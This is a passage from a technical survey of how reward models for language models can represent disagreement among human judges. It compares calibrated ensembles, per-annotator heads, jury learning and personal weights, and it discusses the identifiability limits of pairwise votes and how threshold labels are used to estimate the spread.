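Only the data that Zhang and colleagues used consistently include several people's judgments of the same item. For MultiPref, 189 paid workers recruited through Prolific judged an average of 225 examples each, and the organizers used their education to assess expertise. About 1,000 paid workers in the United States, recruited through Scale AI, rated HelpSteer2. With only a few annotators per item, the data can miss a real division. If a population splits six to four, four random annotators will all choose the same answer about 16% of the time. The model can correct for this only by learning from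 many similar pairs.

The conflicts in PRISM's data come mostly from differences between criteria rather than between people. One of its datasets, RPR, is synthetic and gives each prompt pairs of criteria that reverse the preference, so one answer might win on symbolism and the other on color theory. HelpSteer2 scores attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and an answer can win on one and lose on the other. Zhou and colleagues say they use such data to simulate inconsistent human annotation. Their router therefore learns which criterion suits a prompt, and a weight of 0.6 on a component would not mean that 60% of people share its preferences.

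The diffusion model trained on ratings used 569,000 examples from several public sources, each scored on some of 19 attributes. Each example has only one set of scores, so the training data never show two people disagreeing about the same answer. The model can learn a spread only when similar answers have different scores, which may happen because judges differ, because the sources use different rating guidelines or because the answers differ in ways that the frozen language model's summary doesn't capture. Wang and colleagues compared the model's samples with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings and found that they matched more closely than simple baselines on most measures.

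A developer with access to the ten specialists could avoid much of this ambiguity by having them all rate the same answers and training the five-way classifier on their ratings. The spread would still include differences in how people use the scale, since a strict specialist's 3 may mean the same as a generous specialist's 4. Asking specialists to compare answers removes that problem, because each applies their own standard to both answers, but it doesn't record how far apart the scores are.

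Even perfect distributions for each answer would not show which specialists hold which view. Suppose another answer, E, also gets six 5s and four 1s. A perfect model would predict the same distributions for A and E whether the same six specialists like both answers or the four who reject A all like E. In the first case four specialists dislike both answers, and in the second every specialist likes at least one.

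## Keeping several reward functions instead of one

Separate reward distributions for each answer do not record which judgments came from the same expert. This matters most when experts differ in their whole outlook. For example, a specialist who distrusts a drug will mark down every answer that recommends it, while a colleague who trusts the drug will mark the same answers up. The alternative is to keep several reward functions, each scoring every answer from one point of view.

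### Two answers that divide the specialists

Suppose ten specialists rate two new answers, F and G, and each answer gets five 5s and five 1s. If the same five specialists give both answers a 5, all ten are indifferent between F and G. If five give F a 5 and the other five give G a 5, every specialist prefers one answer by four points. Each answer's rating distribution is the same in both cases.

| Situation | Prefer F | No preference | Prefer G |
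|---|---|---|---|
| The same five like both answers | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Opposite camps like F and G | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Prediction from separate distributions | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The last row treats the two scores as independent, as DPL does, which is wrong in both situations. The difference between the situations matters because a chatbot that offered both answers would give all ten specialists something they like if the camps are opposed, but only five if the same camp likes both.

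Two reward functions with equal weights can record whether the same specialists like both answers. If the same five like both, one function scores F and G at 5 and 5 and the other scores them at 1 and 1. If the five who like F dislike G and the others prefer G, one function scores them at 5 and 1 and the other at 1 and 5. This is called a joint distribution because it gives the probability of each combination of scores.

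### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define when a set of reward functions represents a population. They call the set an ensemble, although its members are supposed to hold different preferences and not merely to start from different random numbers. Each function $r_j$ has a weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights sum to 1. The ensemble's predicted share for answer A over answer B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

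$$\hat p(A \succ B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]$$

$\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Let $p^*$ be the share of people who prefer A. The ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated if $\hat p$ equals $p^*$ for every prompt and every pair of answers. It is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared gap between $\hat p$ and $p^*$ is at most ε.

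No scalar model can fit the specialists' votes on answers A, B and C, but a weighted mix of two reward functions can. One function, with a weight of 0.6, scores the three answers 5, 3 and 4, and the other, with a weight of 0.4, scores them 1, 3 and 4. The mix predicts that 60% of specialists prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and all prefer C to B, which matches the votes exactly.

Fang and colleagues classify ensembles with distributional reward models because the members' scores for any one answer form a distribution. An ensemble also records which scores for different answers come from the same member. Fitting one requires only vote shares, not annotator identities. Vote shares are not enough to determine which annotators belong to which group, so Halpern and colleagues accept any ensemble that matches the shares, whether or not its members correspond to real groups of people.

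### How many functions an ensemble needs

An ensemble with one reward function per person would be perfectly calibrated but far too large to use. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small one can be nearly calibrated. They draw $k$ people at random and give each person's reward function equal weight. The predicted share is then the result of polling $k$ people, so its average squared error is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, where $p^*$ is the true share. This error is never more than $1/(4k)$. At least one draw must do as well as the average, so an ensemble of about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ functions with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ always exists.

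By this bound, eight functions can reduce the error to 0.031, a typical gap of about 18 percentage points, and 100 functions can reduce the gap to 5 points. Fewer may sometimes be enough, as the two functions for A, B and C show. The proof does not provide a way to find the ensemble, because nobody observes people's complete reward functions.

Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally hard even with ideal data. Suppose a prompt has $m$ possible answers and a developer knows the exact vote share for every pair. Some ensemble of $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ functions, or 46 for ten answers, will always match those shares. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find a perfect ensemble in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

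A calibrated set of reward functions may include some with extreme views, but their weight is limited. A function's disagreement score is the probability that it and a random annotator prefer different answers in a random pair. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest possible score, plus a margin that depends on the calibration error. For any β of at least 2, outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the weight, and a developer can remove them with a limited loss of calibration.

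This guarantee is weakest where people disagree most. In MultiPref, the majority's share averages 63%, so a function that always picks the majority's choice has a disagreement score of 37%, and one that always picks the minority's choice has a score of 63%. No function can be an outlier, because that would take a score above 74%. On such data, the theorem neither protects a dissenting school of specialists nor excludes a harmful view.

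### Fitting what earlier functions left unexplained

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the soft labels. The loss is the squared gap between the vote share and the Bradley-Terry probability.
2. Calculate the residual for each pair, meaning the observed vote share minus the ensemble's predicted share.
3. Train a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint, with the residual as its target.
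4. Add the new model, and recalculate all the weights to minimize the squared error on the training data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error on validation data stops falling or the ensemble reaches a chosen size.

For the six-to-four vote on A and B, a first model that favors A predicts a share of 1 for A. The residual is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which shifts the next model toward B. Step 4 can then set the weights near 0.6 and 0.4.

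The loss as printed has an odd effect where the ensemble already matches the votes. The residual there is zero, and a target probability of zero means a strong preference for whichever answer the dataset lists second. If the order of the answers is random, the average target is the residual plus one half. The next model's target is then 0.5 on a matched pair and 0.1 for A on the six-to-four pair.

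### Tests of the ensembles

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models, each based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on four datasets. They compared the ensembles' squared error on new prompts with the lowest error that any single function could reach if it always favored the majority's answer. Ensembles of two to four functions had lower error than this on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

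Two reward functions can easily beat the floor, the lowest error a single function can reach. A single function predicts either 0 or 1 for each pair, so its squared error on a pair that experts split six to four is at least 0.4², or 0.16. Two functions that always favor opposite answers predict 0.5 for every pair, and their squared error on that pair is only 0.01. Over a whole dataset, the error of always predicting 0.5 equals the floor plus the average majority share minus 0.75, so it is below the floor whenever the average majority share is below 0.75.

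| Dataset | Pairs | Judges of each pair | Average majority share | Error of always predicting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | Two crowdworkers and two domain experts | 63% | 0.12 below the floor |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | Three to five paid annotators | 74% | 0.01 below the floor |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Ten reward models | 76% | 0.01 above the floor |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | About eight human labelers | 84% | 0.09 above the floor |

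On MultiPref, the only dataset with domain experts among the judges, an ensemble could therefore beat the floor without learning anything about the answers. The result on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, is better evidence, because the ensemble had to learn which pairs people agreed on. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative, a scalar reward model that predicts vote shares, because Halpern and colleagues treat a single reward's output as a binary vote.

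The measured errors also include noise from the small panels. With four annotators and a true share of 0.6, even a perfect ensemble would have an expected error of 0.24/4, or 0.06. The noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so it doesn't change which one is best.

To test whether the functions differed, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and ranked them with every function. The rankings differed within each ensemble, least on the Reddit data. The published examples differ more in style than in outlook. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the answers that five functions ranked highest were all cautiously neutral but varied in length and emphasis. For a prompt asking for the most difficult sport, the first and fifth functions ranked the same answer highest. The researchers selected these prompts by hand, so the examples don't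 show how often such differences occur.

### One output per annotator

If a dataset records who gave each judgment, a developer can model each judge. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) did this for classifiers in *Dealing with Disagreements*, before language-model reward training became common. Their network has a shared part that reads the text and a separate output layer, or head, for each annotator. Each judgment trains only the shared part and the head of the annotator who gave it. With a head for each of the ten specialists, the model could learn that the same five people like both F and G.

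They tested the design on 27,665 social-media posts that 18 general annotators had labelled for hate speech. At least three people labelled each post, and annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. The majority vote of the heads had an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. F1 combines the share of hateful posts found with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Eighteen separate classifiers scored 53.5, because many had too little data. Training took 22 minutes for the shared network, 21 for the majority-label classifier and 158 for the separate classifiers.

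The heads also did less well when annotators had few labels. On a set of Reddit posts labelled for six emotions by 82 annotators, the heads beat the majority-label classifier on only two emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and some had never marked a post as showing a particular emotion. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four of the six emotions, although the ranges of scores still overlapped.

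### Panels of modelled judges

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) needed far fewer labels per person. In its dataset, 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 online comments for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five annotators per comment and at least 20 comments per annotator. The network combines representations of the text, the individual annotator and the annotator's groups, such as age, race and political affiliation, so it can use information from similar people when an annotator has few labels. *Jury Learning* acknowledges the risk that relying too much on similar people would erase unusual views.

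A developer then specifies a panel, for example twelve seats, six of them for women. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings within each panel. The final score is the median of these averages.

On new comments, the predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a model that used only their groups and 0.90 for one trained on combined labels. Knowing the individual therefore helped much more than knowing the group. For 550 real panels of ten annotators, predictions of the panel's mean were off by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.41 for the model trained on combined labels.

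Some of the gain may come from modeling how strict each annotator is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fixed offset for each annotator made individual predictions far more accurate. A reward model trained on comparisons would gain nothing from such an offset, because it adds the same amount to both responses' scores and cancels out.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design panels, and analyzed 16 of the panels. The share of non-White jurors on these panels was 2.9 times the share of non-White annotators in the dataset. The panels' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments, a figure that reflects the change of both model and panel.

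### Shared reward functions with personal weights

Newer methods carry the idea over to reward models and reduce what each person has to supply. In the low-rank approach, a developer learns a few basis functions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from many people's comparisons, and describes person $n$ by $K$ weights:

$$r_n(a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\, v_k(a)$$

The Bradley-Terry model turns these personal rewards into predicted preferences. Suppose one basis function scores A, B and C as the enthusiasts do (5, 3 and 4) and another scores them as the critics do (1, 3 and 4). An enthusiast then has weights of 1 and 0, a critic has 0 and 1, and someone halfway between them has 0.5 and 0.5. Once the basis functions are fixed, adding an eleventh specialist means estimating that person's two weights.

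*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines this method with a jury. Each juror's reward model ranks a set of candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman cites Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that as few as ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new user's weights. Some versions forbid negative weights, but Freedman allows them so that one person can dislike a quality that another values, which would be needed to represent rival schools of thought.

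Freedman tested the method on simulated annotators representing the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basis functions were six moral dimensions, such as care, loyalty and purity. After 20 comparisons per annotator, the estimated rewards ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the true rewards. This was a favorable test, because the basis functions were exactly the dimensions on which the annotators differed.

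The voting rule mattered most when a panel was divided. Panels of 30 from a single century chose the same answer under all four rules tested in seven of nine cases. Panels that mixed the centuries did so on one question out of three. On gender equality, plurality voting and instant-runoff voting most often elected the 16th-century panel's choice. The Borda count and Copeland's method, which picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head majority votes, most often elected the 20th-century panel's choice.

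The ten specialists would face the same problem. Plurality voting and Copeland's method would choose answer A, but the Borda count would rank C first. The result also depends on who is on the panel. If a developer picks five enthusiasts and five critics, A and C tie. Keeping several reward functions makes such decisions visible, but someone still has to make them, unless the developer adopts a fixed principle such as optimizing for the worst-off group.

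### What identities cost

Models of individual judges need a record of who gave each judgment, and the jury method also needs the judges' backgrounds. Many datasets lack this information. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that existing methods tend either to require annotator identities or to produce sets of possible rewards that don't directly adapt to a new user. Pairwise-calibrated ensembles are in the second group, because a developer must still work out which reward function suits a given user.

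The identities of specialists on a small panel are easy to record but hard to hide. A model with one output per specialist predicts how each physician would judge a disputed treatment in cases they never saw. Experts may reasonably object to that, or want their predicted votes withdrawn when they change their minds.

### Ten specialists instead of thousands of annotators

| Method | Identities needed | Judges in the main test | Labels per judge |
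|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | No | Human annotators, some of them domain experts, and reward models | Not used |
| One head per annotator | Yes | 18 general annotators | About 4,800 on average |
| Jury learning | Yes, with backgrounds | 17,280 general annotators | At least 20 |
| Shared functions with personal weights | Yes | Simulated annotators | 20 comparisons |

Whether ten specialists are enough depends on whom the model should represent. If the goal is to reproduce the views of these ten people, more judgments from each of them help. If the goal is to represent the profession, they help only up to a point. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives an error bound that approaches a constant above zero as a fixed set of raters gives more and more labels. With $m$ raters who each judge $n$ examples, the variance of the measured loss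 has two parts:

$$\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{mn} + \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{m}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variation among one rater's examples, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between raters. If both equal 1, then 1,000 judgments from ten specialists give a variance of 0.101, while one judgment from each of 1,000 specialists gives 0.002. The bound is lowest when every example comes from a different rater. But a personal model can't learn anything reliable about a person from one judgment.

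A pairwise-calibrated ensemble has the same limit. Ten functions, one for each specialist, would match the panel perfectly, but their typical error against the wider profession could reach 16 percentage points. The generalization theorem of Halpern and colleagues assumes that each pair goes to freshly drawn annotators, so it does not guarantee that more pairs from the same ten people would reduce this error. The ensemble's main advantage, that it does not require annotators to be identified, also matters little here because the developer already knows who the ten specialists are.

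Separate heads would suit the panel better, but they need many judgments from each specialist. If 1,000 is a reasonable minimum, as the emotion data suggest, and each judgment takes five minutes, each specialist would need about 83 hours. Starting from a language model that already represents medical text well might reduce the number of judgments needed, but none of these studies tested that with specialists.

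Personal weights need the fewest comparisons, perhaps ten to twenty per person. But they depend on basis functions learned from other people, and general annotators may not disagree about the same things as specialists. If the basis functions capture only length, tone and format, two answers in the same style that recommend opposite treatments will get the same reward whatever the weights. A developer can check for this by holding back some of each specialist's comparisons. If the fitted weights predict the held-back choices on style but do no better than chance on treatment, the basis functions don't capture the disagreement over treatment, and fitting the weights to more comparisons won't fix that.

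## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about the spread

Methods that use soft labels, distributional reward models or sets of reward functions learn mainly from comparisons, so they can recover only what comparisons reveal about expert disagreement. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. A vote share is identifiable because the observed share gets closer to the true one as more judges compare the same pair. The average value of an answer, the spread of its value across experts and the division of experts into camps are harder to recover.

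### Different spreads, same votes

A scalar reward model leaves only the zero point of its rewards undetermined. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, that developers set the zero point by convention or use the rewards only to compare answers. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale by assuming noise of a fixed size.

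A Gaussian reward model drops that assumption and loses the scale with it. Fang and colleagues prove that two changes leave every predicted vote share the same. One adds a constant $b$ to all the means, and the other multiplies all the means and standard deviations by a positive factor $c$:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{(c\mu_A+b)-(c\mu_B+b)}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_A^2+c^2\sigma_B^2}}\right)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

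The constant cancels in the numerator, and the factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Two models could therefore predict the same votes even if one gives answer A a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other gives it 20.

A developer can't use these standard deviations to rank answers to different prompts by how much they divide experts. Doubling every standard deviation would preserve the ranking, but judges only compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant and the factor can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted comparison. A standard deviation of 2 for an answer about dosage and 1 for an answer about surgery therefore doesn't show that specialists disagree more about the dosage.

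Many preference datasets have only one pair of answers per prompt, which makes the problem worse. The developer wants to estimate two means and two standard deviations but has only one vote share. A share of 0.6 determines only the ratio of A's lead to the combined spread, which is about 0.253. Every row of the table has this ratio.

| Mean and standard deviation of A | Mean and standard deviation of B | What the numbers imply |
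|---|---|---|
| 3.50 and 1.96 | 3.00 and 0 | Specialists disagree about A |
| 3.50 and 0 | 3.00 and 1.96 | Specialists disagree about B |
| 3.07 and 0.20 | 3.00 and 0.20 | Specialists nearly agree, and the answers are almost equally good |

More answers per prompt would help. With $k$ answers, the developer has $2k-2$ numbers to estimate after fixing the constant and the factor, and comparing every pair gives $k(k-1)/2$ vote shares. Three answers give three shares for four numbers, so a Gaussian model can fit the votes on A, B and C with an absurd mean for A. Four answers give six shares for six numbers, so four is the smallest number that could be enough, provided that the values are Gaussian and the developer knows the shares exactly. PersonalLLM, one of the datasets that Fang and colleagues used, has about eight answers per prompt, but its judges are ten reward models rather than people.

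With one pair per prompt, the missing information has to come from generalization. The network computes means and standard deviations from the text, so votes on one prompt affect its outputs on similar prompts. Suppose firm recommendations win about 60% of votes against cautious replies on many prompts, whether the cautious replies are good or poor. The network can fit this pattern by giving firm recommendations a wide spread, which keeps the vote share near 50% regardless of the cautious reply's quality. This inference depends on which texts the network treats as similar and will be weakest for rare questions.

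### Why unlimited votes do not reveal average benefit

Dropping the bell curve does not solve the problem. The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues that comparisons cannot always reveal average benefit assumes no particular distribution and holds even with unlimited data. Its proof needs only two answers. Suppose the first is worth 0 to every specialist, and consider two possible panels:

| | Value of the second answer to half the panel | Value to the other half | Average | Share who prefer it |
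|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | +3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Second panel | +1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

On average, the second answer is better for the first panel and worse for the second. Both panels produce the same votes, so a deterministic algorithm must rank the answers wrongly for at least one panel. A Gaussian model would give the two answers equal means, which is wrong for both panels.

The spread is no easier to recover from votes. The standard deviation of the second answer's value is 2 in both panels, but values of +1 and −1 would also split the vote evenly, and so would +100 and −100. Stretching the distances between a judge's scores without changing their order leaves every vote the same.

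### Camps that leave no trace in the vote shares

Vote shares do not even determine how each judge ranks the answers. Suppose a panel of ten specialists compares surgery, a drug and waiting as treatments for one patient.

| | Five specialists rank | The other five rank | Everyone's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | surgery, drug, waiting | waiting, drug, surgery | drug |
| Second panel | drug, surgery, waiting | waiting, surgery, drug | surgery |

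In both panels, every pair of treatments splits the vote five to five. The drug is the compromise in the first panel, but half of the second panel ranks it last. Ten specialists choosing at random would also split evenly on average, so the vote shares cannot show whether a panel is divided into two firm camps or has no opinion.

The number of possible rankings grows much faster than the number of vote shares. Three answers have six possible rankings and three vote shares, while ten answers have 3,628,800 rankings and 45 shares. Halpern and colleagues prove that 46 reward functions can always match the shares for ten answers, but a huge number of different panels can have the same shares.

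Siththaranjan and colleagues use exchanges of this kind to determine which voting rules a developer can calculate from vote shares. Among rules that award points by position in each judge's ranking, only the Borda count and rescaled versions of it qualify. Copeland's method also qualifies because it uses only the winner of each head-to-head vote. Plurality voting does not, since the drug gets no first-place votes in the first panel and half of them in the second. Of the four rules that Freedman tested on simulated juries, plurality and instant-runoff voting require each juror's ranking, so a developer who keeps only vote shares cannot use them.

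Recording who cast each vote solves this problem, because a specialist who prefers surgery to the drug and the drug to waiting can only belong to the first panel. Asking each specialist for a full ranking gives the same information, but neither method shows how strongly anyone holds their view.

### Judges with known backgrounds

When developers know something about the judges, they can try to estimate each judge's reliability along with the rewards. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) do this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, using recorded context such as age or gender. Their motivating example is PRISM, whose judges are 1,500 participants from 75 countries rather than a panel of experts. They use the same formula as Hosseini and colleagues, but replace each expert's trust value with a reliability calculated from the judge's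 context, so judges with the same context have the same reliability.

Votes determine only the product of the reliability and the reward difference. A reliability of 2 with a reward difference of 0.2 gives the same votes as a reliability of 1 with a difference of 0.4. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore write the reliability as a known baseline plus a learned part, and require that the baseline is not zero everywhere and that the learned part cannot reproduce it. If the baseline is the constant 1 and the learned part can also add a constant, a developer can still double every reliability and halve every reward without changing the votes. When both requirements are met, the scale comes from the developer's choice of baseline, not from the judges.

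This model still has only one reward function, so it cannot represent the ten specialists even if the data record which school each one belongs to. All ten prefer answer C to answer B, so if C has the higher reward, both schools must have positive reliability. The model then predicts that both schools lean the same way between A and B, but the six enthusiasts and four critics choose opposite answers.

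Liu, Lu and Sun's main contribution is a method for calculating confidence intervals for the learned rewards. These intervals measure model uncertainty, not the spread, and become roughly half as wide when the number of comparisons quadruples.

### What four votes can show

All these limits would remain if developers knew every vote share exactly. In practice they estimate the shares from small panels. In MultiPref, where ordinary workers and workers with relevant expertise judged each pair, the panel has four members. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error with four votes is

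$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{4}} \approx 0.24$$

The possible results, ignoring recorded ties, have these probabilities:

| Votes for A out of four | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 13.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.6% |

Suppose 60% of experts prefer response A to response B, and a developer polls four of them at random. The panel is unanimous 15.5% of the time, which makes a contested pair look settled, and the majority favors B 17.9% of the time. A three-to-one vote for A is nearly as likely when the true share is 0.9 (29.2%) as when it is 0.6 (34.6%), so the developer can learn little from it about how divided the wider population is. Reducing the standard error of the estimated share to 0.1 would take 24 votes per pair, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 96.

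Fang and colleagues discard evenly split pairs, which adds a bias to this noise. When the true share is 0.6, this removes about 35% of the pairs with four votes and raises the average label from 0.60 to 0.65.

Averaging over many similar pairs reduces random error, but the average describes a type of pair, so it cannot show whether a particular three-to-one vote came from a nearly unanimous profession or a divided one.

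### Two thresholds per answer

Fang and colleagues propose adding absolute judgments to the comparisons. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, one showing whether its value is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and the other whether it is above a high threshold $\tau_2$. The labels sort answers into three groups, roughly bad, normal and good.

If an answer's value follows a bell curve, the shares of judgments above the two thresholds, $q_1$ and $q_2$, determine its mean and standard deviation. Let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Then

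$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose 80% of experts place an answer above 2 and 30% place it above 4. The values of $z$ are 0.84 and −0.52, so the lower threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean and the upper one is 0.52 above it. The two-point gap between them is therefore about 1.37 standard deviations. The standard deviation is 2/1.37, or 1.46, and the mean is 2 + 0.84 × 1.46 = 3.23.

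Fang and colleagues train on both kinds of data. Their loss adds the Gaussian loss on vote shares to a weighted cross-entropy for predicting which of the three groups an answer belongs to. They prove that, if the true means and spreads vary smoothly with the text, the errors in estimating them shrink as the data grow. The rate depends on the smaller of the two datasets, so more comparisons cannot fully make up for a lack of threshold labels. These labels are also less informative when the thresholds are close together, which makes the two labels nearly redundant, or far out, which gives nearly every answer the same label.

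The formulas assume a bell curve, and they fail on the most divisive answers. For answer A, 60% of the specialists' ratings are above 2 and the same 60% are above 4, so $z_1 - z_2$ is zero and no finite standard deviation fits. The results are still implausible when the two percentages differ slightly. If 62% placed an answer above 2 and 58% above 4, the formulas would give a standard deviation of about 19 and a mean of 7.9 on a five-point scale. Thresholds at all four steps of the scale would give the full distribution of ratings, which is what Zhang and colleagues' five-way classifier learns.

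Small panels also make the estimates unstable. If eight of ten experts place an answer above 2 and three place it above 4, the estimated standard deviation is 1.46, as before. It falls to 1.11 if nine experts place the answer above 2, and rises to 1.91 if only seven do.

Fang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known means and standard deviations, using random lists of ten numbers as prompts and answers. They compared their two-threshold model with a scalar model and a Gaussian model trained on votes alone. Averaged over 20 runs, the two-threshold model was the most accurate at recovering the true means and spreads and at predicting preferences. It still outperformed the Gaussian model when the researchers randomly changed up to 40% of the threshold labels. But the votes and threshold labels were generated from the same bell curves, so the simulation could not show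 what happens when they come from different judges.

### Results for trained reward models

For real text, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from three automatic scorers: the public reward model Skywork and the DeepSeek language models V4 Pro and V4 Flash. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref.

| Source of threshold labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
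|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian model) | 78.3% | 0.178 | 60.9% | 0.233 |
| Skywork | 82.9% | 0.151 | 61.3% | 0.228 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 0.164 | 60.5% | 0.232 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.1% | 0.158 | 61.0% | 0.230 |

The thresholds raised accuracy on RewardBench by two to five points but changed accuracy on PPE-P by less than half a point. Similarly, Skywork's labels raised the 1-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 48.1% to 67.0% but left its PPE-P accuracy at 56.8%.

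The gains also depend on the dataset. When Fang and colleagues trained the largest model on HelpSteer2, its RewardBench accuracy was 88.2% without thresholds and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them. Adding thresholds raised its PPE-P accuracy from 60.4% to between 61.3% and 61.8%.

These tests cannot show directly that the thresholds solved the identification problem. Accuracy and the Brier score depend only on predicted preferences, which stay the same when every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same factor, so a Gaussian model with the wrong scale would score as well as one with the right scale. The thresholds must have helped in some other way, and the simplest explanation is that the labels carried information about which answers were good. The scorers were accurate on RewardBench, at 93.1% for Skywork, 86.1% for V4 Pro and 81.7% for V4 Flash. The labels' accuracy cannot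 be the whole explanation, because the largest model trained with V4 Flash's labels did better than V4 Flash alone. A scalar model trained on the same extra labels would have separated the two effects, but the published comparisons do not include one.

Fang and colleagues also found that means and standard deviations were strongly correlated in the Gaussian model and less so when thresholds were used. They interpret this as evidence that the thresholds separate quality from disagreement. But if people disagree more about good answers than bad ones, or the reverse, the two should be correlated, and a weaker correlation is not necessarily more accurate.

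### Whose spread the thresholds measure

The source of the threshold labels is a more serious problem for measuring expert disagreement. The two DeepSeek models graded each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and completeness, with output randomness turned off. Fang and colleagues combined these grades with fixed weights. Skywork gave each answer one score. The researchers then set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each scorer's results.

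Each answer therefore has one score and falls on one side of each threshold. There is no group of experts of whom 80% say yes at one threshold and 30% at another. A network that learned every label perfectly would give almost every answer a standard deviation near zero. The network learns a larger one only because it cannot predict the automatic scorer's grade exactly from the text. To that extent, the standard deviation measures how hard the scorer is to predict.

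Human disagreement still affects the model through the vote shares, but these determine only the ratio of the lead to the combined spread. The scorer's labels can also conflict with the votes. If a scorer places answer A in the top group, A gets the same labels as an answer that all ten specialists admire. Once the model's mean for A is above the upper threshold, a smaller standard deviation lowers the loss on those labels, even though the specialists are split six to four.

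Randomly changing labels in the simulation does not test for this problem, because random changes add noise around the right distribution, whereas an automatic scorer replaces the experts' distribution with a single opinion. The scorer may also consistently agree with one school of thought.

The method allows human judges to supply the threshold labels. Ten specialists could each sort every answer as unacceptable, acceptable or good, and the share in each category would describe their disagreement. They might not have to sort every answer. Fang and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench fell little when they used only half of the threshold labels, although accuracy does not show how well the model recovered the spread.

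A developer could already run a version of this test on HelpSteer2 by taking the threshold labels from its paid annotators' individual ratings and comparing the resulting standard deviations with those from an automatic scorer.

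## How closely trained models reproduce human disagreement

A reward model can fail to learn the spread of human judgments even when its training data contain it. Researchers check this on answers that several people have judged and that the model did not see in training. A model can look better or worse depending on what they measure.

### Accuracy, AUROC, distances and the noise ceiling

Preference accuracy is the share of judgments in which the model gives the higher reward to the answer the judge chose. It does not measure whether the model captures how divided the judges were. If six of ten specialists prefer answer A to answer B, a model that ranks A higher agrees with six of them whether its reward margin is 0.4 or 4, and no model can agree with more.

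To test whether a model can identify contested pairs, researchers use its output to score how contested each pair seems. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair scores higher than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model can have a high AUROC and still predict the wrong vote share for every pair.

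Distance measures compare the whole predicted distribution with the recorded one. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences in probability over all the options, from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Answer A received six 5s and four 1s. If a model predicts six 4s and four 2s, the Manhattan distance is 2, the same as for a prediction of ten 3s. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first prediction and 2 for the second, because it takes into account how far apart the ratings are.

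The number of judges limits how well a model can score on all of these measures. If 60% of experts prefer A and four of them vote, a model that predicts exactly 0.6 will still miss the recorded shares by a Manhattan distance of about 0.41 on average. With 100 votes, the average distance falls to 0.08. The noise ceiling is the best result a perfect model could get against a given panel, although for a distance it is a minimum, because smaller distances are better.

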